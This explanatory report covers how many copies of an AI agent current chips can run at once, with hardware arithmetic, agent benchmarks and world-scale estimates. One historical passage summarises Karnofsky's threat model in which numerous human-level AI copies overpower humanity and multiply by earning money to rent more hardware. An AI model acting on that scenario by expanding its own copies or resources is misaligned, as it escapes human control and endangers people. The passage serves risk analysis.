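# Running Many AI Agents in Parallel: How Many Copies Compute Allows and What They Would Change

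## What does it mean to run many copies of an AI at once?

Running AI agents in parallel means using one trained AI model for many separate tasks at the same time. A company that has trained a model can start a thousand or a million sessions of it and give each its own task, so that one repairs a program while another reviews contracts. The company does not have to retrain the model for each session, but it needs enough computer chips to run them all. The number of sessions therefore depends on how many chips are available and how efficiently they run the model. This number matters to economists because hardware that does human work could change the value of human work, and to AI researchers because the sessions could do AI research.

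### Weights, training and inference

The models in this report are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. A developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting the weights until the output is good. Training a leading model takes months on a large cluster of chips. Running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, is called inference.

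Models handle text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. They produce output one token at a time, and each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a thousand-word answer takes about 130 to 800 trillion. This amount of computation is why models run on specialised AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, Epoch AI ranks these chips as the most important physical input to both training and running AI.

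Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, which fits on a portable hard drive. The developer therefore pays for the model's skill once, in training, and then only for chip time, whereas someone has to pay for law school for every new human lawyer.

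### A copy is a session, not a machine

Many copies of an AI can share the same chips. The operator loads one set of weights into the fast memory of a group of chips, which then runs many sessions together. In Epoch AI's worked example, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips holds Kimi K2.6 and can serve hundreds of users at once. At each step, the chips fetch the weights from memory and use them to compute the next token for every session in the batch. Fetching half a terabyte to produce one token for a single user would leave most of the rack's computing capacity unused.

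Each session has its own context, which consists of the instructions it started with, the documents it has processed and everything it has produced so far. The chips keep a stored record of that text (the KV cache) while the session is active. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a trained model with its own context. Copies are like browser tabs, which all run on one installed program but have different pages open.

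All copies of a model start with the same abilities and blind spots, and they diverge only as their contexts fill with different material. If one copy discovers something useful, the others don't have it until somebody passes it to them as text or trains it into the weights. Once the operator loads improved weights, though, every new session has the improvement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) counts this among the real differences between AI agents and human staff, because a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents, while humans have to pass know-how from one person to the next.

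An agent is a copy that works on a task over many steps. Hadfield and Koh describe it as a system that takes general instructions, then forms and carries out complex plans without step-by-step direction. Their example is Codex, a software engineering agent that OpenAI released in May 2025. A chatbot session answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent session can spend hours editing a file, running the program and fixing the errors it finds. It may also start helper sessions, called sub-agents. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes real agent traffic as having long contexts, many tool calls and bursts of sub-agents. One person can easily run a dozen agents, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of agents.

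### Agents, full-time equivalents and workers replaced

Published figures for "AI workers" can differ a thousandfold, partly because their authors count different things.

Concurrent agents are the agents running at the same moment, and there are far fewer of them than agents started in a day. A service that starts a million ten-minute sessions, spread evenly over 24 hours, has about 7,000 running at once. The number a system can run also depends on speed, because chips can serve more sessions if each one gets its tokens more slowly. The AA-AgentPerf test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, therefore fixes the speed each agent must get and finds the largest number of agents a system can sustain at that speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model, it uses targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, so the same machine has a different capacity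 at each target.

Full-time equivalents convert the agents' running time into human working weeks. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, which gives

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

so one agent that runs without a break supplies the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make this conversion when they turn 1.9 billion concurrent agents, a projection for a relatively cheap model, into the working hours of 8 billion people. As they point out, the comparison covers hours alone. An agent that writes ten times as fast as a person counts as 4.2 workers, and so does an agent that spends the whole week going in circles. The factor also assumes round-the-clock work. If agents sit idle half the time for want of tasks, it drops to 2.1.

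Some estimates measure output instead of hours. In 2025, Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that corresponds to a day of human work. It calculated the second number in two ways, one based on the speed of human thought (about 380 words a minute) and the other on how many tokens GPT-5 needs for a software task that takes a person an hour. The two methods gave answers several times apart, which suggests that the idea of a human-equivalent is loose. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

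The number of workers replaced is the number of people whom employers stop paying because agents do their work, and it can't be calculated from chip capacity alone. Epoch AI noted that its estimate of 7 million digital workers did not mean that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, since there were many tasks the models could not do however much computing power they had. A million agents that can do nine tenths of a job may replace a great many people or hardly any, depending on whether the last tenth still needs a person and how much more of the work customers want once its price falls.

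### Where the idea comes from

Economic reasoning about copyable workers predates language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be very hard and that scanning a brain might be easier. Researchers would learn how small units such as brain cells respond to their inputs, record every unit and connection in one person's brain, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The resulting "upload" would behave like the original person and could make copies of itself.

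Most of the essay is about the consequences of copying. Human workers take two decades to raise and train, but a copied upload is ready to work at once. The number of uploads could therefore grow as quickly as factories built hardware for them, provided somebody paid for it. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living. Investors lend the money for the hardware, and the copies repay it from their fees. A few such lawyers are enough to push the price of contract law down to the lowest fee that any of them will accept, and lawyers who want more lose their work. In Hanson's account, total wealth still rises, and people who own a share of the new capital can end up richer even as their wages fall.

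Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended the scenario to a whole society of "ems", short for emulations. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Wages settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, and the economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories can produce labour as fast as any other equipment. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over, which is fairly close to how people now use agent sessions.

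Hanson has so far been wrong about the order of events. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but language models came first. They also differ from ems in ways that affect the economics. Each em needs its own brain hardware, whereas sessions of a language model share theirs, and an em can refuse to be copied. But Hanson's central argument about labour requires only workers that factories can produce, so it matters little whether they come from brain scans or training runs.

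Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the argument to trained AI in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. His subject was danger: AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. To show that there could be, he took figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI from the human brain. Suppose a human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Then the computing work that went into training could instead pay for

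10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

That is 300 million copies for one year each, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky added that the copies could increase their number further by earning money to rent more hardware or by researching how to run AI more cheaply.

Both inputs are assumptions. The computing assumed for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, although Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give a larger population at a later date. The answer is also in copy-years, which is different from the number of copies that could run at once. If the training run took four months, the same chips working at the same pace could run nearly a billion copies at once, because in a year they could do the training run's arithmetic three times. The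 division also counts only arithmetic, but chips that generate text spend much of their time moving data out of memory. Even so, training a model takes so much more computing than running one copy for a year that anyone who can train it can also run many copies.

The best-known description of running many copies of an AI is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and operates at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, which could work separately or together. Amodei is not a neutral party, since Anthropic sells access to AI models, but his essay also discusses limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells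 in a laboratory dish grow at their own pace, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. More intelligence may then add little, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei expected such limits to constrain AI at first, and expected AI to find ways around many of them later.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine that the country had 50 million inhabitants. The number is a supposition meant to help a national security adviser think about the threat, though people have since quoted it as if it were a forecast.

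### The reasoning they share

Hanson, Karnofsky and Amodei disagree about what kind of mind does the work and whether to welcome it, but they rely on much the same reasoning. Labour limits how much an economy can produce, and its supply grows slowly because people take a long time to raise and train. The world's population grows by less than one percent a year. Chips are manufactured, and their number can double within a year. Epoch AI's data from November 2026 show total AI computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in twelve months. If labour runs on chips, its supply could grow as fast as the supply of chips, or faster if each chip also comes to run more copies.

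Doubling the number of agents doubles the supply of labour only in tasks that agents can do, and only while there is useful work left for the additional ones. Somebody also has to pay for the chips, a condition Hanson attached in 1994.

If the reasoning holds even in part, agents would take over work that people now do, which would affect employment, wages and economic growth. They would also speed up AI research, which could make models cheaper to run and so allow more agents to do more research. The research speedup might well come sooner, because it needs far fewer agents. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would be a tiny share of a world workforce of billions, but they would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI companies together employed at the time, not all of whom were researchers.

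## How many agents can one rack of chips serve?

A rack of 72 current Nvidia chips can serve from about 200 to about 12,000 agents. The number depends mainly on the size of the model, how much text is in each agent's context, and how fast each agent has to write. It also depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic, how fast they read data from memory, and how much memory they have.

### How a chip serves many copies at once

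Every request to a language model starts with prefill, in which the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. For each token, they compute numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to relate later tokens to that one. They store these numbers in the KV cache so that they don't have to process the same text again. In the next stage, decode, the chips produce the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

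Different parts of the hardware limit prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips fetch the weights from memory and use them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. During decode, they fetch the same weights to produce only one token per session. This takes so little arithmetic that the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The usual limit on decode is therefore memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units.

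Batching makes decode efficient because the chips fetch hardly more weight data for 500 sessions than for one. But each session has its own KV cache, which the chips have to read again for every token that session produces. The cache grows with every token in the context, so an agent with a long history uses more memory than a short chat, and more bandwidth for each token it writes.

Chips can compute and move data at the same time: while they work on one layer of the model, the weights of the next layer are already loading. Epoch AI therefore estimates how long a piece of work takes with a simple rule:

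time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

If a batch needs 5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of data movement, it takes about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for three quarters of that time.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, the open model with a trillion weights. The model is a mixture of experts, so many of its weights form separate blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, it uses only 32 billion weights for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much data movement, because hundreds of sessions need different blocks and the chips have to fetch nearly all the weights at every step.

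The rack is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. It has a theoretical peak of 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory that can deliver 576 terabytes per second. Each session has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of sessions in the batch.

*Prefill arithmetic.* At two operations per token for each weight in use, one session needs

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 512 trillion operations,

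which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per session.

*Prefill data movement.* Fetching the 500 gigabytes of weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch. Writing the KV caches adds almost no time because each is only 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. They are small because Kimi stores its keys and values in compressed form.

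During decoding, the chips fetch the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total however many sessions share the batch. They also read every session's KV cache at each step. With an average of 8,500 tokens in context, each cache is about 300 megabytes, and reading it adds 0.5 milliseconds per session over the whole answer.

In its decode arithmetic, Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds per session in the explanation but 0.5 in the formula for the complete cycle. The table uses 0.5.

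| Work for one batch, in milliseconds | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens per session | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens per session | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Total | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

If the rack did prefill and decode in turn, the memory would be nearly idle during one and the arithmetic units during the other. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill. They cut the input of new sessions into pieces and process these alongside the decode steps of sessions already under way. Work from both stages then overlaps, so the rule applies to the totals in the bottom row. Arithmetic and data movement take equally long when

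1.5 × B = 869 + 0.5 × B, which gives B = 869.

Adding a session to the batch raises the rack's total output up to about 870 sessions, because all the sessions share each fetch of the model's weights. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, and new sessions only slow down the others. The rack can produce at most 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 tokens per second.

Epoch AI's more detailed calculation, which allows for attention work that overlaps less neatly, gives 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another. If decode arithmetic takes 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5, the crossover moves to about 1,090 sessions and the maximum rises to 770,000 tokens per second. The ideal figures are therefore accurate to within about 25%, and that error is small compared with the losses on real hardware.

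### Speculative decoding

Decode is slow because the chips fetch half a terabyte of weights to produce one token per session. Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each fetch. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the text to check already exists, as in prefill. The system keeps the predictions that match what the large model would have produced and discards the rest. Some models have built-in components that make these predictions, so they don't need a separate draft model.

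Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding makes decode about three times faster at a given batch size, but the whole request only 1.6 to 2 times faster, since prefill doesn't speed up. The gain exists only while memory bandwidth is the limit, because checking several guesses takes more arithmetic than producing one token, and a large enough batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Speculative decoding also lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, so a rack reaches its maximum output with fewer sessions.

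### From specifications to real racks

Racks don't reach the speeds on their specification sheets. To estimate the shortfall, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of speed tests. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step for communication and scheduling.

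These losses lower Epoch AI's estimate to 400,000 tokens per second, and a rough check gives nearly the same number. At 65 percent efficiency, 667,000 tokens per second becomes 433,000. A session that gets 35 tokens per second takes 28.6 seconds to produce 1,000 tokens. If speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third, the fixed delays take up 1.7 of those seconds, or 6 percent, which leaves about 408,000 tokens per second.

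Epoch AI chose 35 tokens per second, about 26 English words, as the lowest speed that users find acceptable, and several commercial models ran at about that speed in spring 2026. The number of sessions is then

400,000 ÷ 35 = 11,400 per rack, or about 160 per chip.

This is far more than 870 because a batch of 870 would give each session many times the speed it needs, so the operator can keep adding sessions until each runs at 35 tokens per second. The rack has enough memory at this context length, since 11,400 caches of 300 megabytes take up 3.4 terabytes, about a quarter of the total.

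The figure of 11,400 is extrapolated from smaller systems, and the calibration is weakest for a full rack. The uncalibrated model overestimated performance in the test runs fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput, and even the fastest runs used far fewer chips than a rack holds.

### What long contexts do to the number

Agents usually work with more than 8,000 tokens. A coding agent, for example, accumulates files, error messages and its own earlier output. Epoch AI also modelled requests with 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. It published those results only as world totals, but dividing them by the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks they cover gives an average per rack. The GB300 is the newer version and has about 50% more memory.

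| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second per rack | Agents per rack at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 417,000 | 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 300 |

Sixteen times as much input cuts the number of agents a rack can serve by a factor of 40. The arithmetic for the weights grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length, because the model has to relate every token to all the earlier ones.

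The estimate of 300 is too pessimistic for agents, however. Epoch AI acknowledges that it modelled every request as a single turn, so the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for each 1,000 it produces. In a real session, nearly all of that text was already present on the previous turn. If its keys and values are still in the KV cache, the chips have to process only the new text, such as the output of the last command.

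Epoch AI's figures are enough to estimate the effect. Suppose that 96 percent of the input is already in the cache, which is typical of recorded coding sessions. The remaining 4 percent accounts for less than 8 percent of the prefill arithmetic, so arithmetic stops being the limit and the cache itself takes over. At 35 kilobytes per token, a session with 128,000 tokens has a cache of 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it 35 times per second takes 157 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. At 30 percent efficiency the rack delivers about 173 terabytes per second, of which fetching the weights 35 times per second uses 17.5. The rest is enough for

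155.5 TB/s ÷ 157 GB/s = about 990 agents.

Reuse therefore more than triples the number of agents. Speculative decoding would raise it further, because each read of the cache would yield several tokens. Memory limits the rack to about 2,900 agents, since the weights leave 12.9 terabytes free and each agent needs 4.5 gigabytes. These figures are calculated from one rack's specifications and fitted efficiencies, but tests with recorded agent sessions give numbers of the same order of magnitude.

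### Measurements with recorded sessions: AgentPerf

Most speed tests send unrelated requests of fixed length and reuse nothing between them. AA-AgentPerf instead replays the work of coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes how the company recorded three open models fixing problems in public software projects. The inputs range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. The test pauses after each tool call, typically for one second, to simulate the time a program takes to run.

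All the simulated agents stay active for the whole test. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), sessions run for up to 200 turns, and operators may reuse caches, use speculative decoding, and run prefill and decode on separate chips, as they would in production. In the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis doubled the number of agents until the system missed its speed target, then narrowed the range to find the largest number that met it.

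For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip at the lowest speed target, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. A rack of 72 GB300 chips would therefore serve about 4,100 agents, close to the 3,600 calculated for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input. The speed target can be compared only approximately with Epoch AI's 35 tokens per second, because NVIDIA gives it as 30 and Artificial Analysis lists 20 for that tier. The agreement between the two totals is also partly luck, because DeepSeek needs more arithmetic per token, which lowers its number, while cache reuse and the slower target raise it.

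The gap between the two chips also calls for caution, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that its configurations might have more room for improvement. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. These figures count only the power that the chips and their memory draw, which works out at 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 chip. A data centre also has to power processors, networking and cooling, so it would serve fewer agents per megawatt of its total supply.

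Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result from a number of agents to a curve that plots total throughput against the speed each agent gets. Its throughput figures now include input tokens, even those served from the cache, so dividing them by an agent's writing speed doesn't give the number of agents.

### Measurements with recorded sessions: AgentX

SemiAnalysis built its AgentX test from longer sessions. Its staff routed their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a program that recorded every request (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). The published test has 393 of these sessions. To protect privacy, it replaces the original text with artificial text but keeps the length and timing of each request and the overlap between requests.

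The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. The median pause between requests is 3.84 seconds, and 44 percent of the sessions start at least one sub-agent. The sessions come from heavy users, and Claude Code adds more text to the context than some other agent programs, so AgentX is probably towards the demanding end of agent work.

The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, published results for three open Chinese models (vLLM, 2026). For each model, they chose the setup with the highest throughput that gave at least nine in ten requests more than 50 tokens per second.

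| Model | Weights | Chips | Sessions | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 12 GB300 | 256 | 21 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2 B300 | 24 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300 | 48 | 3 |

If these numbers scaled in proportion to the number of chips, a rack of 72 GB300 chips would serve about 1,500 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro but only about 200 of Kimi K3. MiniMax M3 is the smallest of the three models, yet each chip serves fewer sessions of it than of DeepSeek, so the number of weights alone doesn't reliably predict how many sessions a chip can serve. That also depends on how much a model compresses its KV cache and how much of the cache it reads at each step.

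In AgentPerf, the same type of chip ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with nearly three times as many agents per chip as in AgentX. AgentX has much longer inputs, with a median of 88,000 tokens in the DeepSeek runs, and vLLM required a higher speed in its AgentX test.

A session in AgentX also doesn't correspond exactly to one copy. Each session counts once even while several of its sub-agents are running, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, so 50 sessions can have more than 50 requests in progress. But sessions spend part of their time waiting for tools. At 58 tokens per second, the speed DeepSeek reached, the median output takes 7.7 seconds to write and the median pause is half as long, so a typical agent would be writing about two thirds of the time. During the pause it needs no arithmetic, but its KV cache still takes up memory.

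### Keeping the cache

Reuse works only if the cache is still there when the agent comes back from its tool call. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, without requiring a minimum speed. The fast memory had room for the keys and values of about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session, and 91 percent of the input was already cached there. Eight B200 chips have two thirds as much memory but had room for only about half as many tokens, 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions on the B200 chips, the share of input already in the cache fell to 73 percent.

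When fast memory runs out, the system can move caches to the server's ordinary memory and load them back later. In a test of AMD's software, loading the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while processing the text again took about 2.5 seconds. In the B200 test, ordinary memory supplied nearly 20 percent of the input. On the H200, which has less fast memory than the chips in those two tests, relying heavily on this method made delays unreasonably long as the number of users grew.

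Software can also lose a cache that would have fit in memory. One change to AMD's software raised the reused share of the input from 5.6 to 96.45 percent with the same chips and 48 sessions. Before the change, the system found most of the matching text but threw it away because a small piece needed to resume from it was missing. A system with several groups of chips must also send each session back to the group that holds its cache, or it has to process the whole history again.

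Sub-agents are also hard to serve because many start with a fresh context, with no cached work to reuse, and they tend to arrive in bursts. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that GB300 racks served many more sessions than GB200 racks but also had more of these bursts, which delayed the first token of each answer. Both racks used separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. When prefill and decode share chips, one long input can delay other sessions' short turns. On B300 chips, limiting each request to 512 tokens of prefill per step in vLLM raised total throughput by up to 93 percent and made sessions run about 2.3 times as fast.

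### More copies or faster copies

The same rack can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The table below applies Epoch AI's figures to the original example of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The last column includes the calibrated losses and assumes that speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third.

| Tokens per second for each session | Sessions per rack, ideal | Sessions per rack, with losses |
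|---|---|---|
| 35 | 19,000 | 11,700 |
| 100 | 6,700 | 3,600 |
| 200 | 3,300 | 1,400 |

In the ideal case, the rack produces 667,000 tokens per second at all three speeds, so doubling the speed of each copy exactly halves the number of copies. With losses included, going from 35 to 200 tokens per second makes each copy 5.7 times as fast but leaves only an eighth as many copies, and the rack's total output falls from about 408,000 to 289,000 tokens per second. Output falls because each step has a fixed delay, which takes up a larger share of a short answer time than of a long one.

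Measurements show a similar drop in throughput. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, vLLM processed up to 130,000 tokens per chip per second, and 83,000 when it had to keep sessions above 50 tokens per second. Both figures include all input tokens, most of which come from the cache. If all 256 sessions wrote continuously at 58 tokens per second, only about 1,200 of the 83,000 would be new output.

Comparisons between chips also depend on the chosen speed. NVIDIA reports that at 160 tokens per second per user, its new Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on AgentX. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result. A machine close to its top speed can serve very few sessions, so part of the advantage may come from choosing a speed at which the GB300 rack does badly. The result doesn't show that a Vera Rubin rack could run 30 times as many agents as a GB300 rack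 at 35 tokens per second.

The right speed depends on whether someone is waiting. A person watching an agent edit a program wants quick replies, and Quilici and colleagues put the usual delay before the first token at no more than about 5 seconds for nine in ten requests. An agent working overnight doesn't need to respond that quickly. In one AgentX run, a scheduling change raised output by 141 percent but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An operator with a long queue of unattended work might gladly accept that wait for the extra output, though it would be intolerable in a chat window.

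## How many agents could the world's AI chips run?

The AI chips that reach the market from 2025 through 2027 could run roughly 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, or almost 2 billion on a cheaper model. Stewart (2026) gives these figures in *The Epoch Brief*, citing a report by Jason Li of Epoch AI. Other methods, applied only to the chips OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025, give estimates from about 100,000 to about 80 million agents.

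The most direct estimate multiplies the capacity of one rack by the number of racks. Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips worldwide at the end of 2025, or roughly 48,000 racks. With 8,000 tokens of input per session, they could serve about 570 million sessions of Kimi K2.6. With 128,000 tokens of input, most of it already in the cache, a rack serves about 990 agents, and the world total drops to 48 million. Most published estimates start from other figures, partly because they predate such measurements and partly because they were meant to count workers instead of sessions.

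### Dividing compute by the brain

agents = operations per second available ÷ 10^15

This method assumes that an AI as capable as a person needs as much computing power as a human brain. A common guess for the brain is 10^15 operations per second. Karnofsky's calculation used a tenth of that.

Epoch AI tried the method on OpenAI in October 2025, for comparison with its own estimate of 7 million digital workers. It put OpenAI's stock at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixture of chips as a number of Nvidia's H100. About 44 percent of these, or 480,000, were running models, and the rest were training them or testing research ideas. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed. That gives about 10^25 operations per day, and

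10^25 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.16 × 10^20 operations per second

1.16 × 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and mistakenly calls it about 500 times smaller than 7 million, when it is 70 times smaller. Part of that gap comes from counting the brains as running day and night and Epoch AI's digital workers as running eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour workdays, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million.

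The weak point of the brain method is its assumption that a model needs as much compute as a brain. A GPT-5 session that writes 35 tokens per second uses 3.5 to 21 trillion operations per second, which is 50 to 300 times less than the 10^15 assumed for a brain. If such a session can do a person's work on some task, the brain method undercounts the available workers for that task by a similar factor. The method was more useful before there were capable models to measure, because it doesn't require knowing what the model will look like.

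### Reusing the training cluster

copies = tokens per second the training cluster can produce ÷ tokens per second per copy

This method turns Karnofsky's argument into a number of copies running at once. The size of the cluster follows from the training run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Running the model takes two. If the developer trains on D tokens in T seconds, and the chips work equally efficiently at both jobs, the cluster can produce

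(6 × weights × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × weights) = 3 × D ÷ T tokens per second.

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on how many weights the model has, because a larger model needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. Training on more text in the same time does increase the number of copies. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days can then produce 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for 130,000 copies at 40 tokens per second each.

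In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a writer who goes by devrandom used measured speed instead. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens per second when it runs that model, so

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies.

This is nine times the result for a 100-day run, even though Llama 3 learned from a similar amount of data, about 15 trillion tokens, because the 70-billion-weight model was small for its cluster. Training it takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which 24,000 H100s can do in about a week at 40 percent of their rated speed. Meta was also training a model with 400 billion weights at the time. If each chip's speed falls in proportion to the number of weights, the same cluster could run only about 210,000 copies of the larger model.

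As in Karnofsky's calculation, arithmetic alone probably overstates the number of copies. But a developer has more chips than those in its training cluster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that training runs took 40 percent of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. All of its chips could therefore run about two and a half times as many copies as the chips it used for training.

The formula implies that the number of copies would fall sharply if researchers found a way to train a capable model on far less text, because training would then need a smaller cluster, which could run fewer copies. Devrandom thinks this unlikely and compares the training text with what a child takes in. At about 10 million bits per second for 20 years, a child receives about 6 × 10^15 bits, roughly 30 times as many as Llama 3's training text contains. The comparison is loose, since most of what a child sees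 each second repeats the second before, but it gives some reason to doubt that human-level learning requires very little data.

A more serious problem is that a copy may need far more than 40 tokens per second to do a person's work. Recent models improve their answers by writing out long reasoning first, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to do a task at expert level, the cluster can do only one percent as many tasks in the same time. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* applies this argument to earlier estimates by Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, which implied that the computing power used to train the first AI that outperforms top experts could also run tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. If that AI relies on heavy computing at run time, the number could be much smaller,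 particularly if it arrives soon, while chips are still scarce. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, also expects fewer simultaneous copies of each new model if developers scale up computing at run time, and notes that the best system could use many orders of magnitude more computing than weaker ones.

### Counting tokens

workers = tokens the models produce per day ÷ tokens a person gets through in a working day

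Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI starts from the amount of text the company's models produce, which Epoch AI calculated in two ways. One divides the 10^25 operations per day from the brain comparison by 100 to 600 billion operations per token. The result is 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day, which Epoch AI gives as 10 to 100 trillion.

The other calculation starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which was 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Growth at that rate would bring it to about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It added a quarter as many for companies that connect their own software to the models, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Its median estimate, combining both calculations, was 19 trillion tokens a day.

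People don't produce tokens, so the next step is to find a human equivalent. Epoch AI took the speed of thought, about 380 words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to

380 × 480 minutes ÷ 0.75 = 243,000 tokens,

which Epoch AI rounds to 240,000. Then

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = 79 million workers.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI turned to tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR gives models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a human working day of eight such tasks corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Then

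19 trillion ÷ 8 million = 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 800,000 = 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

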